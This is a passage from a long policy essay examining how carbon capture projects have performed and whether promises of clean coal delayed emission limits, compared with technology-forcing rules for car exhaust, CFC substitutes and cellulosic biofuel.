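Some of that gap was inevitable, because no chemical plant runs constantly. But better reliability alone would not close it. SaskPower reported that in early 2026 the unit ran for almost an entire quarter and still averaged only 2,598 tonnes a day, or 81% of the design rate.

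Carbon capture has at least made it possible for Boundary Dam to burn coal under a strict emissions limit. Canadian rules allow 420 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigawatt-hour, which is less than any coal plant can emit without capture. SaskPower reported that the plant emitted 405 tonnes per gigawatt-hour in the second quarter of 2026, although that figure seems to cover only the days when the capture unit was running.

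**Petra Nova** started in 2017 and captured 72% of its planned volume of CO2 in the first year, rising to 95% in the third. The capture unit caused only 28% of the shutdowns. A small gas-fired plant that supplied its steam caused another 24%, mostly in the first year.

Money was a bigger problem. The project cost $1 billion, which its owners expected to recover by using the carbon dioxide to produce oil. Oil sold for about $100 a barrel when they planned the project, but prices collapsed during the Covid-19 pandemic. The capture plant worked well technically, but it shut down in 2020 and stored nothing for three years. It restarted in September 2023, after the Japanese oil company JX Nippon bought out its American partner.

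**Gorgon** should have been the easiest of the three, because it separates carbon dioxide from natural gas. Western Australia approved the $54 billion gas development in 2009 on condition that it store some of that carbon dioxide, according to Hart Energy. The project had to store at least 80% over any five-year period. Chevron, which runs it, started producing gas in 2016 but did not start storage until August 2019, after final checks showed that water might corrode the pipeline.

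Storing carbon dioxide raises the pressure in the rock, so Chevron has to pump out salty water and inject it elsewhere. Sand came up with the water and clogged the wells meant to receive it. In 2021 Chevron installed equipment to remove the sand, but it concluded that it still could not reach the planned rate without more wells.

In the year to June 2025, Gorgon stored 25% of the 5.22 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that Chevron separated from the gas, according to IEEFA. Chevron promised in 2019 that storage would eventually keep over 100 million tonnes out of the air, about 40% of the site's emissions, according to SPE's *Chevron Starts Up Gorgon Carbon Dioxide Injection System*. By July 2025, Gorgon had stored just over 11 million tonnes, according to Geoscience Australia's *Australia's Energy Commodity Resources 2026*. At the latest annual rate, storing the remaining 89 million tonnes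 would take 67 years.

In its first five years, Gorgon fell 9.5 million tonnes short of the 80% requirement. Chevron kept producing gas and bought offsets, credits for emissions cuts elsewhere, to cover 5.23 million tonnes of the shortfall in 2022. In *Gorgon Gas Development and Jansz Feed Gas Pipeline*, the Environmental Protection Authority favoured raising the target to 100% "where practicable". Clean Air Task Force suggests a stricter rule that would stop Chevron from producing more of the carbon dioxide covered by the target while storage is not working.

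**Kemper** was a new type of power plant designed to turn coal into gas, remove 65% of the carbon dioxide, and burn what remained. Its owner, Southern Company, started building before engineers had finished the design. The cost, including a new coal mine, rose to as much as $7.8 billion. The heat-resistant lining of the coal gasifier flaked off, and its cooling tubes leaked. In 2017 the state regulator ordered the company to stop gasifying coal, partly because natural gas had become cheap. The turbines now burn natural gas, and the plant doesn't capture the carbon dioxide.

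The capture equipment at Kemper reached its 65% target in tests. Clean Air Task Force concludes that the project has little bearing on capture technology. That is true of the capture chemistry, but Southern Company had promised a working coal plant with low emissions, which needed the gasifier as much as Boundary Dam needs its amines.

FutureGen 2.0, a partnership between the US Department of Energy and several companies, planned to refit an Illinois coal plant to burn coal in oxygen, which makes the carbon dioxide easier to collect. The project faced new rules for underground injection, and several lawsuits added to the construction delays. Abdulla and colleagues consider it the most notable example of a project that failed amid legal and regulatory trouble.

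### Were these plants built to learn?

Clean Air Task Force argues that critics often judge projects against a goal their owners did not have. Some companies captured carbon dioxide to sell it and vented whatever they could not sell. Others wanted to test a process at full scale and accepted breakdowns as part of the work. Very few companies had to capture as much as possible or earned more by doing so. Projects performed well where a tax or regulation gave the owner a reason to store carbon dioxide, as at Sleipner and Quest. Quest captured an average of 79% of the carbon dioxide in the gas it treated between 2015 and 2021, against a target of 80%.

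Petra Nova's first three years and the repairs at Boundary Dam support this argument. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which supplied Petra Nova's capture process, says it can now build a similar plant for 30% less, but a completed plant at that price would be stronger evidence than a supplier's estimate. A 2023 University of Oxford working paper, which Gabbatiss cites, found no evidence that experience had made CCS cheaper.

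The argument does not excuse Gorgon, because storage was a condition of its approval, Chevron promised a specific amount, and the project's results have worsened since the first year. A legal requirement probably makes good performance more likely, but it could not make the rock under Barrow Island take in more carbon dioxide.

A plant built for engineers to learn from is also weak support for a promise that CCS will soon be routine. If they still needed full-scale trials to find out how ash affects the equipment, nobody could have known in advance how much carbon dioxide a fleet of such plants would capture.

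### Capacity in 2025 and 2026

The Global CCS Institute (2025), an organisation that promotes carbon capture, reported that 77 projects were working in July 2025, up from 50 a year earlier. Together they could capture 64 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 25% more than the year before.

The Global CCS Institute's *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026) counts 113 working projects at the end of July 2026, but their total capacity had grown by only 6%, to 68 million tonnes. Many of the new projects may be small, or may only transport and store what others capture. The institute also warns that capacity is not the same as the amount actually captured. For example, if the total counts Gorgon at its design rate, it includes more than 2 million tonnes a year that Gorgon does not store.

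The IEA's database, which uses different rules, listed 75 projects with a capacity of 62.5 million tonnes in February 2026, according to Gabbatiss. That is less than 0.2% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. Only seven coal plants were capturing carbon dioxide, five of them in China.

Companies have announced much more capture capacity than they have built. The IEA's *Policy and financing momentum sustain CCUS progress despite setbacks* (2026) puts total potential capacity at about 425 million tonnes a year, including plants already running. This is similar to the previous year's figure, and developers have pushed much of the planned capacity back towards 2035. According to the IEA's *Financing CCUS at Scale* (2026), around 90% of the projects announced for 2035 still lack a final investment decision, which commits a company to pay for construction.

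The most optimistic estimate by Kazlou and colleagues, 370 million tonnes in 2030, required companies to double their plans by 2025, which they do not appear to have done. The Global CCS Institute counts another 56 million tonnes of capacity under construction. If companies finish all of it by 2030 and close nothing, capacity will reach about 124 million tonnes. That is close to the estimate of 110 million, which assumes CCS projects fail about as often as they have in the past.

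## Did the promise of clean coal postpone limits on emissions?

Companies built only a small part of the carbon capture they had planned. Those plans delayed limits on emissions only if politicians put off a limit they could have adopted because they expected the technology to arrive.

In the 1980s, "clean coal" mostly meant cutting the sulphur and nitrogen pollution that causes acid rain. Since about 2000, it has mostly meant capturing carbon dioxide.

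### Acid rain

Coal plants release sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which can drift hundreds of kilometres and fall as acid rain. In the early 1980s Canada repeatedly asked the United States to cut this pollution. President Reagan held that the problem needed more study, as the Los Angeles Times' *In a Fog on Acid Rain* recalled in 1987. Congress had authorised a ten-year study in 1980, and *Acid Rain Controls*, a legal guide from the period, reports that acid rain bills were put on hold pending its results.

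In early 1986 two envoys, Drew Lewis for the United States and William Davis for Canada, recommended that the United States spend $5 billion over five years on cleaner ways to burn coal, according to Time's *Calling for a $5 Billion Remedy*. The trade journal article *Acid rain envoys recommend $5-billion program* notes that they wanted special consideration for technologies that suited plants dependent on high-sulphur coal. A strict limit would have hurt those plants and the mines that supplied them the most, because other power companies could more easily buy cleaner coal.

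Reagan endorsed the report that March. A year later he promised $2.5 billion for test projects and asked industry to at least match it. But his budget request for the next fiscal year did not include the specific funds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Backs Canada on Acid Rain, Asks $2.5 Billion*. Time's *Down Payment For Clean Air* called the promise a "belated gesture" that should smooth his visit to Ottawa the following month.

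The promise cannot explain why Reagan first opposed limits, because he had opposed them for years before the envoys reported. It may have helped him keep opposing them for the rest of his term, since it gave him something to offer Canada. But the ten-year study explains the delay in Congress at least as well as the promise does.

Congress passed limits in 1990, when most of the demonstration projects were still unfinished. By then the politics had changed. George H. W. Bush, who succeeded Reagan in 1989, proposed an acid rain law. That year, George Mitchell of Maine, where acid rain was falling, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. The law capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and let companies trade emission permits.

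Power companies did not need the clean coal programme to comply with emissions limits. In the first years they mostly burned low-sulphur coal, much of it from Wyoming, or installed scrubbers, which some plants had used since the 1970s. The programme produced useful equipment, including improved scrubbers and burners that form less nitrogen oxide. It also helped pay for power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. Two, in Indiana and Florida, ran for years, but a third in Nevada never worked reliably.

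The United States had the technology to limit sulphur dioxide throughout the years when its government was funding the development of better equipment. It was reasonable to seek equipment that could make a limit cheaper, but the country did not have to wait for it before imposing one.

### Europe's twelve plants

In March 2007, European Union leaders set a goal of having up to twelve large demonstration plants for cleaner fossil-fuel power running by 2015. At the end of 2015, Europe had no commercial-scale power plant that captured its carbon dioxide. McLaren and Markusson attribute the general lack of progress in this period to a fall in investment after the financial crisis, high costs and public opposition.

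The same effort provides some of the best evidence that the prospect of carbon capture postponed a specific limit on emissions. In October 2008 the European Parliament's environment committee voted to limit large new power plants to 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour from 2015. No ordinary coal plant could have met that limit without capturing some of its carbon dioxide.

The EU's final law, adopted in 2009, left out the limit. It told the European Commission to consider one in a review due in 2015, but only if carbon capture had proved safe and economically feasible. In the same package of laws, governments set aside 300 million emissions permits to help pay for demonstration plants and new types of renewable energy. The demonstration plants were never built, so the condition for considering a limit was not met.

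The law explicitly tied this deferral to the fix. It is still uncertain whether the limit would have passed without the promised fix. A committee vote is only an early step, and governments that relied on coal had strong reasons to resist. They could also reasonably argue that Europe's power plants already fell under an overall emissions cap, so a separate limit on coal plants might only have freed permits for others to use.

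### Capture-ready plants in Britain

Britain approved new power plants on the understanding that their owners could add carbon capture later. From 2009, developers of fossil-fuel plants of 300 megawatts or more had to leave space for the equipment and identify a possible storage site and a route to it. They did not have to install the equipment by a set date.

McLaren and Markusson argue that "CCS-readiness" helped companies keep building fossil-fuel plants. McLaren adds in a later summary, *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises* (2020), that it supported the promise of continued coal power, and later gas power.

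The promise of clean coal did not postpone limits on British coal plants for long. The energy company E.ON shelved its plan for a new coal plant at Kingsnorth in 2009, and no other company built one. In 2013 Parliament set a limit of 450 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for new plants, which ruled out coal without carbon capture. Ministers ended coal power even though the promised technology never arrived, and the last British coal plant closed in September 2024.

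New gas plants can meet the 450-gram limit without capture, and Britain kept approving them as capture-ready. Ministers would probably have approved many anyway, because gas was replacing coal, which emits about twice as much carbon dioxide for the same electricity.

### American rules that relied on capture

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used carbon capture as the basis for an emissions limit. Under the Clean Air Act, it identifies the "best system of emission reduction" for a type of plant, then sets a limit that plants can achieve with that system. Harvard EELP (2024), an environmental law programme, explains that the technology must be "adequately demonstrated" and its cost reasonable. Opponents can therefore attack the limit by discrediting the technology it is based on.

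The EPA issued its first carbon rules for power plants in 2015. New coal plants had to meet a standard based on capturing part of their carbon dioxide. For existing plants, the agency relied mainly on shifting electricity production from coal to cleaner sources. The Supreme Court suspended the rule for existing plants in February 2016, and in 2022 it ruled that the EPA had lacked the authority to force such a shift.

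After the ruling, the EPA needed measures that a plant could take on site, and few of those cut a coal plant's emissions deeply. Its rule of May 2024 therefore relied on capture far more heavily. EPA (2025) describes how the requirements for existing coal plants depended on when they were due to close:

| Planned closure | Required method or equivalent | Cut in emission rate | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
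| 2039 or later, or never | Capture 90% of carbon dioxide | 88.4% | January 2032 |
| From 2032 to the end of 2038 | Get 40% of heat from natural gas | 16% | January 2030 |
| Before 2032 | None | None | None |

For new gas plants that run most of the time, the rule also based its limits on 90% capture, with the same 2032 deadline. The rule combined technology forcing with an alternative, since a company that did not believe in capture could close its coal plant.

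### How doubts about capture became a case for repeal

Utilities and nearly two dozen Republican-run states sued to block the 2024 rule, calling it unachievable, according to Plumer (2026) in *States Sue Over Trump's Repeal of Climate Rules for Power Plants*. The Trump administration then adopted the argument, and in June 2025 EPA proposed to find that 90% capture was neither adequately demonstrated nor worth its cost, and that companies were extremely unlikely to have the necessary infrastructure by 2032.

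In a letter supporting the proposal, the Iowa Attorney General (2025) and other states agreed that capture "has not been adequately demonstrated yet". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that nobody had demonstrated a 90% capture rate at scale. Lutz and Lawrence (2026) report in *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards* that the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade body, supported the repeal of the capture-based standards.

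In joint comments, the environmental groups Clean Air Task Force and Natural Resources Defense Council (2025) disagreed, arguing that 90% capture was already adequately demonstrated and that the agency had not questioned the evidence on transport and storage. The Sabin Center, a climate law institute at Columbia University, also called the agency's finding an error.

Both sides can point to Boundary Dam, where the chemistry works but the plant has captured much less carbon dioxide than planned. It is doubtful that dozens of American plants could have done better by 2032, with pipelines and storage sites ready.

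The EPA signed the partial repeal of its 2024 Carbon Pollution Standards on 14 September 2026. The repeal removed the limits for existing coal plants and the capture-based standards for new gas plants. EPA (2026) wrote in its fact sheet that the 2024 rule relied on technology "not available at the scale and pace required". GAO's *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards* gives the repeal's effective date as 16 November.

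Twenty-one states, led by New York, sued on 1 October over the EPA's repeal of a rule limiting emissions. They argue that the agency ignored reasonable alternatives and the harm repeal would do to health and the climate (Daly and McDermott, 2026, *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions*). The federal appeals court in Washington had not ruled on the merits by 3 November (Jones, 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*).

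The standard for new coal plants, which is based on partial carbon capture, remains in place for now. The EPA proposed revising it in 2018 but never completed the revision. On the day it signed the repeal, the agency also proposed abolishing this standard and every other greenhouse gas limit for power plants. It held a public hearing on 1 and 2 October, according to EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants*.

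Doubts about carbon capture probably did not cause the repeal. In 2025 the agency's main proposal was to remove all the limits because, it argued, American power plants do not contribute significantly to dangerous pollution. It used the argument about capture as a fallback. The agency now also argues that Congress never gave it authority to regulate power plants for the sake of the climate, an argument that would apply even if every capture plant worked perfectly.

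The doubts gave the administration a narrower case for repeal, which a court could accept without deciding whether the EPA may regulate carbon dioxide at all. They also had some merit, since a regulator that bases a limit on an unproven fix has to defend the fix's poor record, even if polluters could comply in another way.

### McLaren and Markusson's five phases

McLaren and Markusson argue that since the late 1980s governments have repeatedly changed how they express climate targets, and that each change has made room for a new technological promise. They use mostly British examples and date each phase of this history by international climate conferences.

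| Conference | How governments expressed the target | Promised technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases in the air | Nuclear power, larger forests |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Cut emissions by a percentage | Energy efficiency, gas instead of coal, capture at fossil-fuel plants |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Keep carbon dioxide below a set concentration | Burning plant matter for power and capturing the carbon dioxide |
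| Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | Stay within a total carbon budget | Removing carbon dioxide to balance remaining emissions |
| Paris, 2015 | Limit the rise in temperature | Removal on a larger scale, reflecting sunlight away from the Earth |

Computer models of the economy and climate connect the promises to the targets. Modellers typically set a climate goal and have the software find the cheapest way to reach it over many decades. The models discount future costs, so later costs count for less. At a discount rate of 5%, $100 spent on capture in 40 years counts as about $14 today.

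When modellers added carbon capture to their models, keeping coal plants open and fitting capture later became cheaper than closing them. This made the climate goal look cheaper to reach. It also let emissions fall more slowly at first, so near-term cuts looked less urgent.

Companies built little carbon capture, and emissions kept rising. Models could then meet the same goal only with more capture or with technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air. Capture had entered the models as a way to save money, but it became necessary. McLaren and Markusson call such promises "technologies of prevarication".

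Climate scientists Dyke, Knorr and Watson (2021) support much of this account from their own experience. In *Why Net Zero Policies Do More Harm than Good*, they write that the "mere prospect" of carbon capture gave policymakers a way out of immediate cuts. They estimate that cutting emissions by about 2% a year from 1988 would have given a two-in-three chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. They also admit that scientists who privately doubted the later scenarios kept quiet in public.

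The evidence about the models is strong, because anyone can compare a scenario that includes carbon capture with one that does not. The evidence about governments is much weaker, since neither work identifies a minister who dropped a specific limit after seeing a scenario with capture. One promise from the five phases also did quite well, as gas replaced a great deal of British coal. McLaren and Markusson acknowledge that companies switched fuels more widely than they adopted the other fixes, though they think fuel switching still fell far short of its promise.

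### Does hearing about a fix weaken support for cuts?

Experiments can test part of this mechanism. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) gave 984 American adults information about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Those who read about machines that filter the air, or power stations that burn plant matter and capture the carbon dioxide, tended to see climate change as less of a threat, which in turn lowered their support for policies to cut emissions. In some cases, a direct increase in support partly offset this indirect effect. Reading about replanting forests did not lower the sense of threat.

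Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) found the opposite effect for a more alarming technology. They studied more than 650 people, told some of them about spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, and then gave everyone a chance to pay for emissions cuts. Those who had heard about the spraying paid for more cuts, apparently because the idea frightened them.

One study asked about support for policies, and the other observed spending. Together, they suggest that a reassuring fix can make people feel less urgency and a frightening one can make them feel more. Carbon capture at a coal power station is probably closer to the reassuring kind, since it resembles capture at the power stations burning plant matter in the first study, but neither study tested capture at power stations that burn fossil fuels.

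We also can't infer much about politicians from these experiments, because a voter reading one page about a new machine is in a different position from a minister choosing between closing a coal plant and funding a trial. Politicians sometimes cite a future fix as a reason to reject a limit. Lamb quotes Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary, who said that "we shouldn't be flying less" and offered electric planes as a way to cut emissions. Hancock may have opposed limits on flying anyway and used the planes only to defend his position.

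### Would limits have come sooner without the promise?

Coal companies and politicians from coal regions had reasons to resist limits whether or not anyone could capture carbon. The negotiations over the Kyoto treaty in the 1990s suggest that a concession could achieve little against such resistance. The United States wanted to count the carbon absorbed by its forests towards its target. Dyke and colleagues write that it largely got its way, but the Senate still never ratified the treaty.

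Markusson and colleagues observe that technical fixes tend to appear where people are already fighting over a problem. If so, political conflict would produce both promises and delays, and the two would often occur together even if the promises had no effect.

The promise of clean coal may even have brought a limit on emissions closer. In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions by 219 votes to 212. The bill included billions of dollars for carbon capture. Rick Boucher, a Democrat from a coal district in Virginia, had negotiated much of that support and voted for the bill. It would have failed if four supporters had switched sides, so it might not have passed without the support for carbon capture. The Senate never voted on the bill, and it did not become law.

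Supporters of carbon capture also point out that, in most models, meeting strict climate goals requires some of it. Dyke and colleagues, who harshly criticize reliance on such technology, accept that the world will need to remove some carbon dioxide to balance emissions from industries such as aviation and cement. That is a good reason to develop the technology, but it does not justify keeping a coal plant open in the hope of cleaning it up later. The amount of capture in the models also reflects past delay, so it cannot show whether the promise of clean coal caused that delay.

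Government records could help decide between these explanations. If the promise mattered, cabinet papers and notes from negotiations should show undecided politicians giving up a limit because they expected capture to work. If coal interests would have won anyway, the same people should have opposed limits both before anyone offered capture and after it failed. Reagan's record on acid rain fits the second explanation fairly well. The European law of 2009 fits the first better, but its text does not show how many governments would have accepted the limit if capture had not been on offer.

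Britain and the United States both spent years promising to capture carbon from coal. Britain then limited new coal plants and closed its old ones, while the United States is repealing its limits. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had only a few thousand coal miners left in 2009, compared with more than 80,000 in the United States, and also had a carbon price and a legally binding climate target. Britain's case suggests that the promise alone was not enough to stop a government from limiting coal. It does not show whether Britain would have acted sooner without the promise, and no comparable country went without one for long enough to settle that.

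## What happened with cars, refrigerants, biofuel and cigarettes?

Self-destructing bomblets, self-deactivating mines and carbon capture were mostly offered before a binding limit or in place of one. With cars, refrigerants and biofuel, governments set a binding requirement before industry had a product ready to meet it. Cigarette makers, by contrast, sold a supposedly safer product while American lawmakers set no limit on what the smoke contained. Comparing the four gives some idea of whether a fix is more likely to arrive when the law requires it before it is ready.

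### Cars

Car exhaust contains hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust system where metals such as platinum help turn these gases into less harmful ones. Dexter (1979) traced the converter's history for the US transport department in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*. In 1957 the car makers' researchers called converters the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons, but warned readers not to expect them soon. One difficulty was that lead, which refiners added to petrol, ruined the catalyst.

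Events in California suggest carmakers' estimates of what was possible depended partly on the competition. A 1963 state law called for exhaust controls on new cars within a year of officials certifying that practical ones existed. In March 1964 the carmakers told the state that they could not equip cars before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them catalytic converters from outside suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could equip the 1966 models with their own controls. Instead of using the converters, they adjusted the engines and in some cases added an air pump.

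Congress passed a much stricter law in December 1970. From the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed, and a 90% cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. Carmakers could use any technology they liked. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit quoted members of Congress who called the standards "drastic medicine" designed to "force the state of the art".

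The law also had what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". EPA could suspend the 1975 standards for one year if a maker had tried in good faith to meet them, effective technology was not available, and the delay was essential to the public interest. The National Academy of Sciences was to study the technology separately, and its findings also had to support the delay.

Five companies asked for the extra year in spring 1972. EPA had results from 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had run the 50,000 miles for which the law required the controls to keep working. The academy had concluded that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", although it thought the larger makers might succeed if they could replace worn catalysts and drivers could buy petrol with very little lead. William Ruckelshaus, who ran EPA, adjusted the test results for fuel, wear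 and mass production, decided that the makers had not proved their case, and refused the request.

In February 1973 the court sent the decision back to him and asked for firmer grounds for his prediction. It thought that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one, because a refusal could disrupt an industry on which a large share of American jobs depended.

Ruckelshaus also had little independent information. Vinsel points out in *Establishing the State of the Art* that a legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing emissions research since 1969, when the Justice Department sued them for allegedly conspiring to hold the technology back. Suppliers and rivals provided some information. Engelhard, which made catalysts, announced in 1972 that one of its converters had stayed within the 1975 limits for 50,000 miles. Ford objected that Engelhard had used unusually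 clean fuel and oil and had not followed the official driving cycle. In December 1972 EPA certified that a Honda engine met the limits without a converter.

On 11 April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but set interim limits for 1975. In the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), he explained that he feared shortages of parts and faulty assembly if every factory started fitting converters at once. For California, which had about a tenth of national sales, he therefore set limits that he expected every maker to need converters to meet. Elsewhere he allowed 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. These limits were roughly four times what the 1970 law would have allowed, but about half the 1974 limits and 83% below what a car with no controls emitted. Time reported that the makers were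 angry anyway.

Most 1975 models had catalytic converters. General Motors fitted them to all its cars, Chrysler to 75%, Ford to 70% and American Motors to a third. A converter added about $110 to the price of a car. General Motors had told Congress that drivers would recover the cost through fuel savings, because a converter let engineers tune the engine for efficiency again.

Carmakers were right that they could not meet the full standard by 1975, but Congress's deadline still led them to fit an unfamiliar device to most new cars that year. The dates in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) show that meeting the full limits took much longer.

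| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 law, grams per mile | Original model year | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Congress relaxed it to 1.0 for 1981, then required a 60% cut by 1994 |

EPA and Congress moved the dates several times. In 1975 EPA granted another year because it feared that converters might emit dangerous amounts of sulphates, which did not happen. That June, President Ford asked Congress to hold the current limits until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975).

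The limit on nitrogen oxides took the longest to arrive, only partly because the technology was missing. The converters of 1975 could not remove nitrogen oxides. A three-way converter can remove all three pollutants, but only if a sensor and a small computer keep the ratio of air to fuel close to 14.5 to 1. Early in 1975 a General Motors vice president called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California announced test results for a Volvo that had one. The car emitted 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile, within every limit in the 1970 law. Congress still relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit in 1977.

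The makers had some fair objections to that test. The Volvo had a small four-cylinder engine, while many American cars had six or eight. California's procedure was easier than EPA's, and the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles. But a study published by the California Air Resources Board found that almost all makers adopted three-way converters between 1979 and 1981, when the tighter limits took effect. New cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

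Lee and colleagues studied patents on emission controls from 1970 to 1998 to find the law's effect, and concluded that the standards had induced innovation and that American companies had become more innovative relative to foreign ones. Dexter gives foreign companies more credit and thinks Congress might have weakened the standards further if Volvo and Saab had not been trying to defend their American sales with better technology. The two findings are compatible because a company can file many patents on a device and still be slow to sell it.

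### Refrigerants

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic chemicals that companies once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could break down the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research and promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. The company also warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. So DuPont was mainly asking for time to settle the science, and did not offer a new chemical in exchange for avoiding restrictions.

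The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. That was fairly easy, because manufacturers could switch to pump sprays. Refrigerators and air conditioners needed a new chemical, and DuPont had been looking for one since the mid-1970s. By 1980 it had found several that would work in some uses.

*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) dates the end of the manufacturers' research programmes to about 1981. The companies expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, so customers would not buy them without a law. In 1980 EPA had proposed freezing the remaining uses, but industry blocked the plan, and the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, opposed new regulation. The manufacturers knew which chemicals to work on, but for about five years they had no reason to do so.

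In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont explained why it had previously wanted to wait, and then supported an international limit on CFC emissions. It said substitutes were lacking because neither "the market-place" nor "regulatory policy" had provided incentives, and estimated that with those incentives it could sell alternatives in volume in roughly five years.

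A year later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. Richer countries promised to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete phase-out.

DuPont did not accept that it had to stop production entirely until March 1988, after a scientific panel assembled by NASA reported new evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Company officials said at the time that substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away. But six months later, DuPont announced that it would start commercial production of one of them, 134a, in 1990. It brought its first range of substitute refrigerants to market in 1991, ACHR News reports, and was making eight blends by the end of 1994, ahead of the treaty's schedule.

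DuPont's 1986 forecast of five years was therefore about right, unlike most of the promises examined so far. The company knew its chemistry well and had made the forecast conditional on a law that then passed. Smaller companies also worked on replacements. *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?*, in The Scientist, described a Florida firm that had moved from petroleum work to a replacement for CFC solvents.

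Within a decade of the treaty, the world had cut CFC production and use by more than 80%. By 2018, it had stopped 99% of the production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

Some of the substitutes also caused harm. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain chlorine and still damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs, so governments had to phase them out too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) such as 134a do not damage the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of 134a warms the planet more than 1,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The CFC it replaced in car air conditioners and refrigerators has about 10,000 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, so 134a was still a large improvement. In 2016 governments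 agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut the use of HFCs as well.

Dugoua measured how much work on substitutes followed the treaty by counting the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate molecules. The counts were low and flat until 1987 and then rose steeply. To check that the rise did not just reflect general growth in chemical research, she compared the molecules with air pollutants that have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Relative to this group, patents on CFC substitutes rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method, which builds a closer match from a weighted mix of the comparison chemicals, gave increases of about 135% and 180%. The size of the effect is uncertain, but it was large under both methods.

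### Biofuel

In 2007 Congress passed the Energy Independence and Security Act, which required refiners and importers to use cellulosic fuel, though hardly anyone was making it. Most American ethanol comes from maize grain, but cellulosic fuel comes from stalks, grass, wood and other fibrous plant matter, which competes less directly with food. The act set the requirement at 100 million gallons for 2010, rising every year to 16 billion gallons in 2022.

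The industry missed the target from the start. The law called for 500 million gallons in 2012. EPA lowered that to less than 9 million, and producers registered about 20,000. For 2022, EPA required 630 million gallons. Output was close to that, which was about 4% of the law's original target for that year.

Even this figure overstates progress on the technology Congress had in mind, which turns plant material such as straw into liquid fuel. In 2014 EPA decided that gas from landfills and some other waste sites could count as cellulosic fuel if it powered vehicles, and gas has made up most of the total since. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) projects that gas will still make up most of it through 2027, along with some ethanol made from maize-kernel fibre at existing ethanol plants. Growth now depends largely on how many trucks and buses can run on natural gas.

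EPA has kept lowering the requirement. In June 2025 it partly waived the volume for 2024, and in 2026 it did the same for 2025, both times because production had fallen short. EPA's *Detailed Fact Sheet* (2026) lists the requirement as 1.21 billion gallons for 2025, 1.36 billion for 2026 and 1.43 billion for 2027, measured as the equivalent amount of ethanol. The 2027 requirement, five years after the final deadline, is about 9% of Congress's original target.

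Engineering problems and cost explain much of the failure of cellulosic biofuel. Cellulose is hard to break down into sugar, so making fuel from it takes extra processing and expensive enzymes. Dirt in the bales of stalks can also jam or wear out the machinery. DuPont, which had replaced CFCs on schedule, opened a plant in Iowa in 2015 that could in principle make 30 million gallons a year, but its successor company decided to sell the plant two years later. Cheaper oil after 2014 also made it harder for such plants to earn a profit.

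The law's design did not help, because it required refiners to buy the fuel but did not require the companies developing it to produce any. When EPA expected a shortfall, it had to lower the requirement to the amount it thought producers could supply. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the 2012 figure because EPA had set it optimistically to encourage the industry. The court objected that this punished refiners for a failure they could not control.

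That objection is fair, but it meant the binding rule was waived almost automatically whenever the fix was late. The waivers also left investors unsure how much fuel the law would require by the time a new plant opened. Refiners could keep selling ordinary petrol, whereas car makers could not legally sell a car that failed the emission test.

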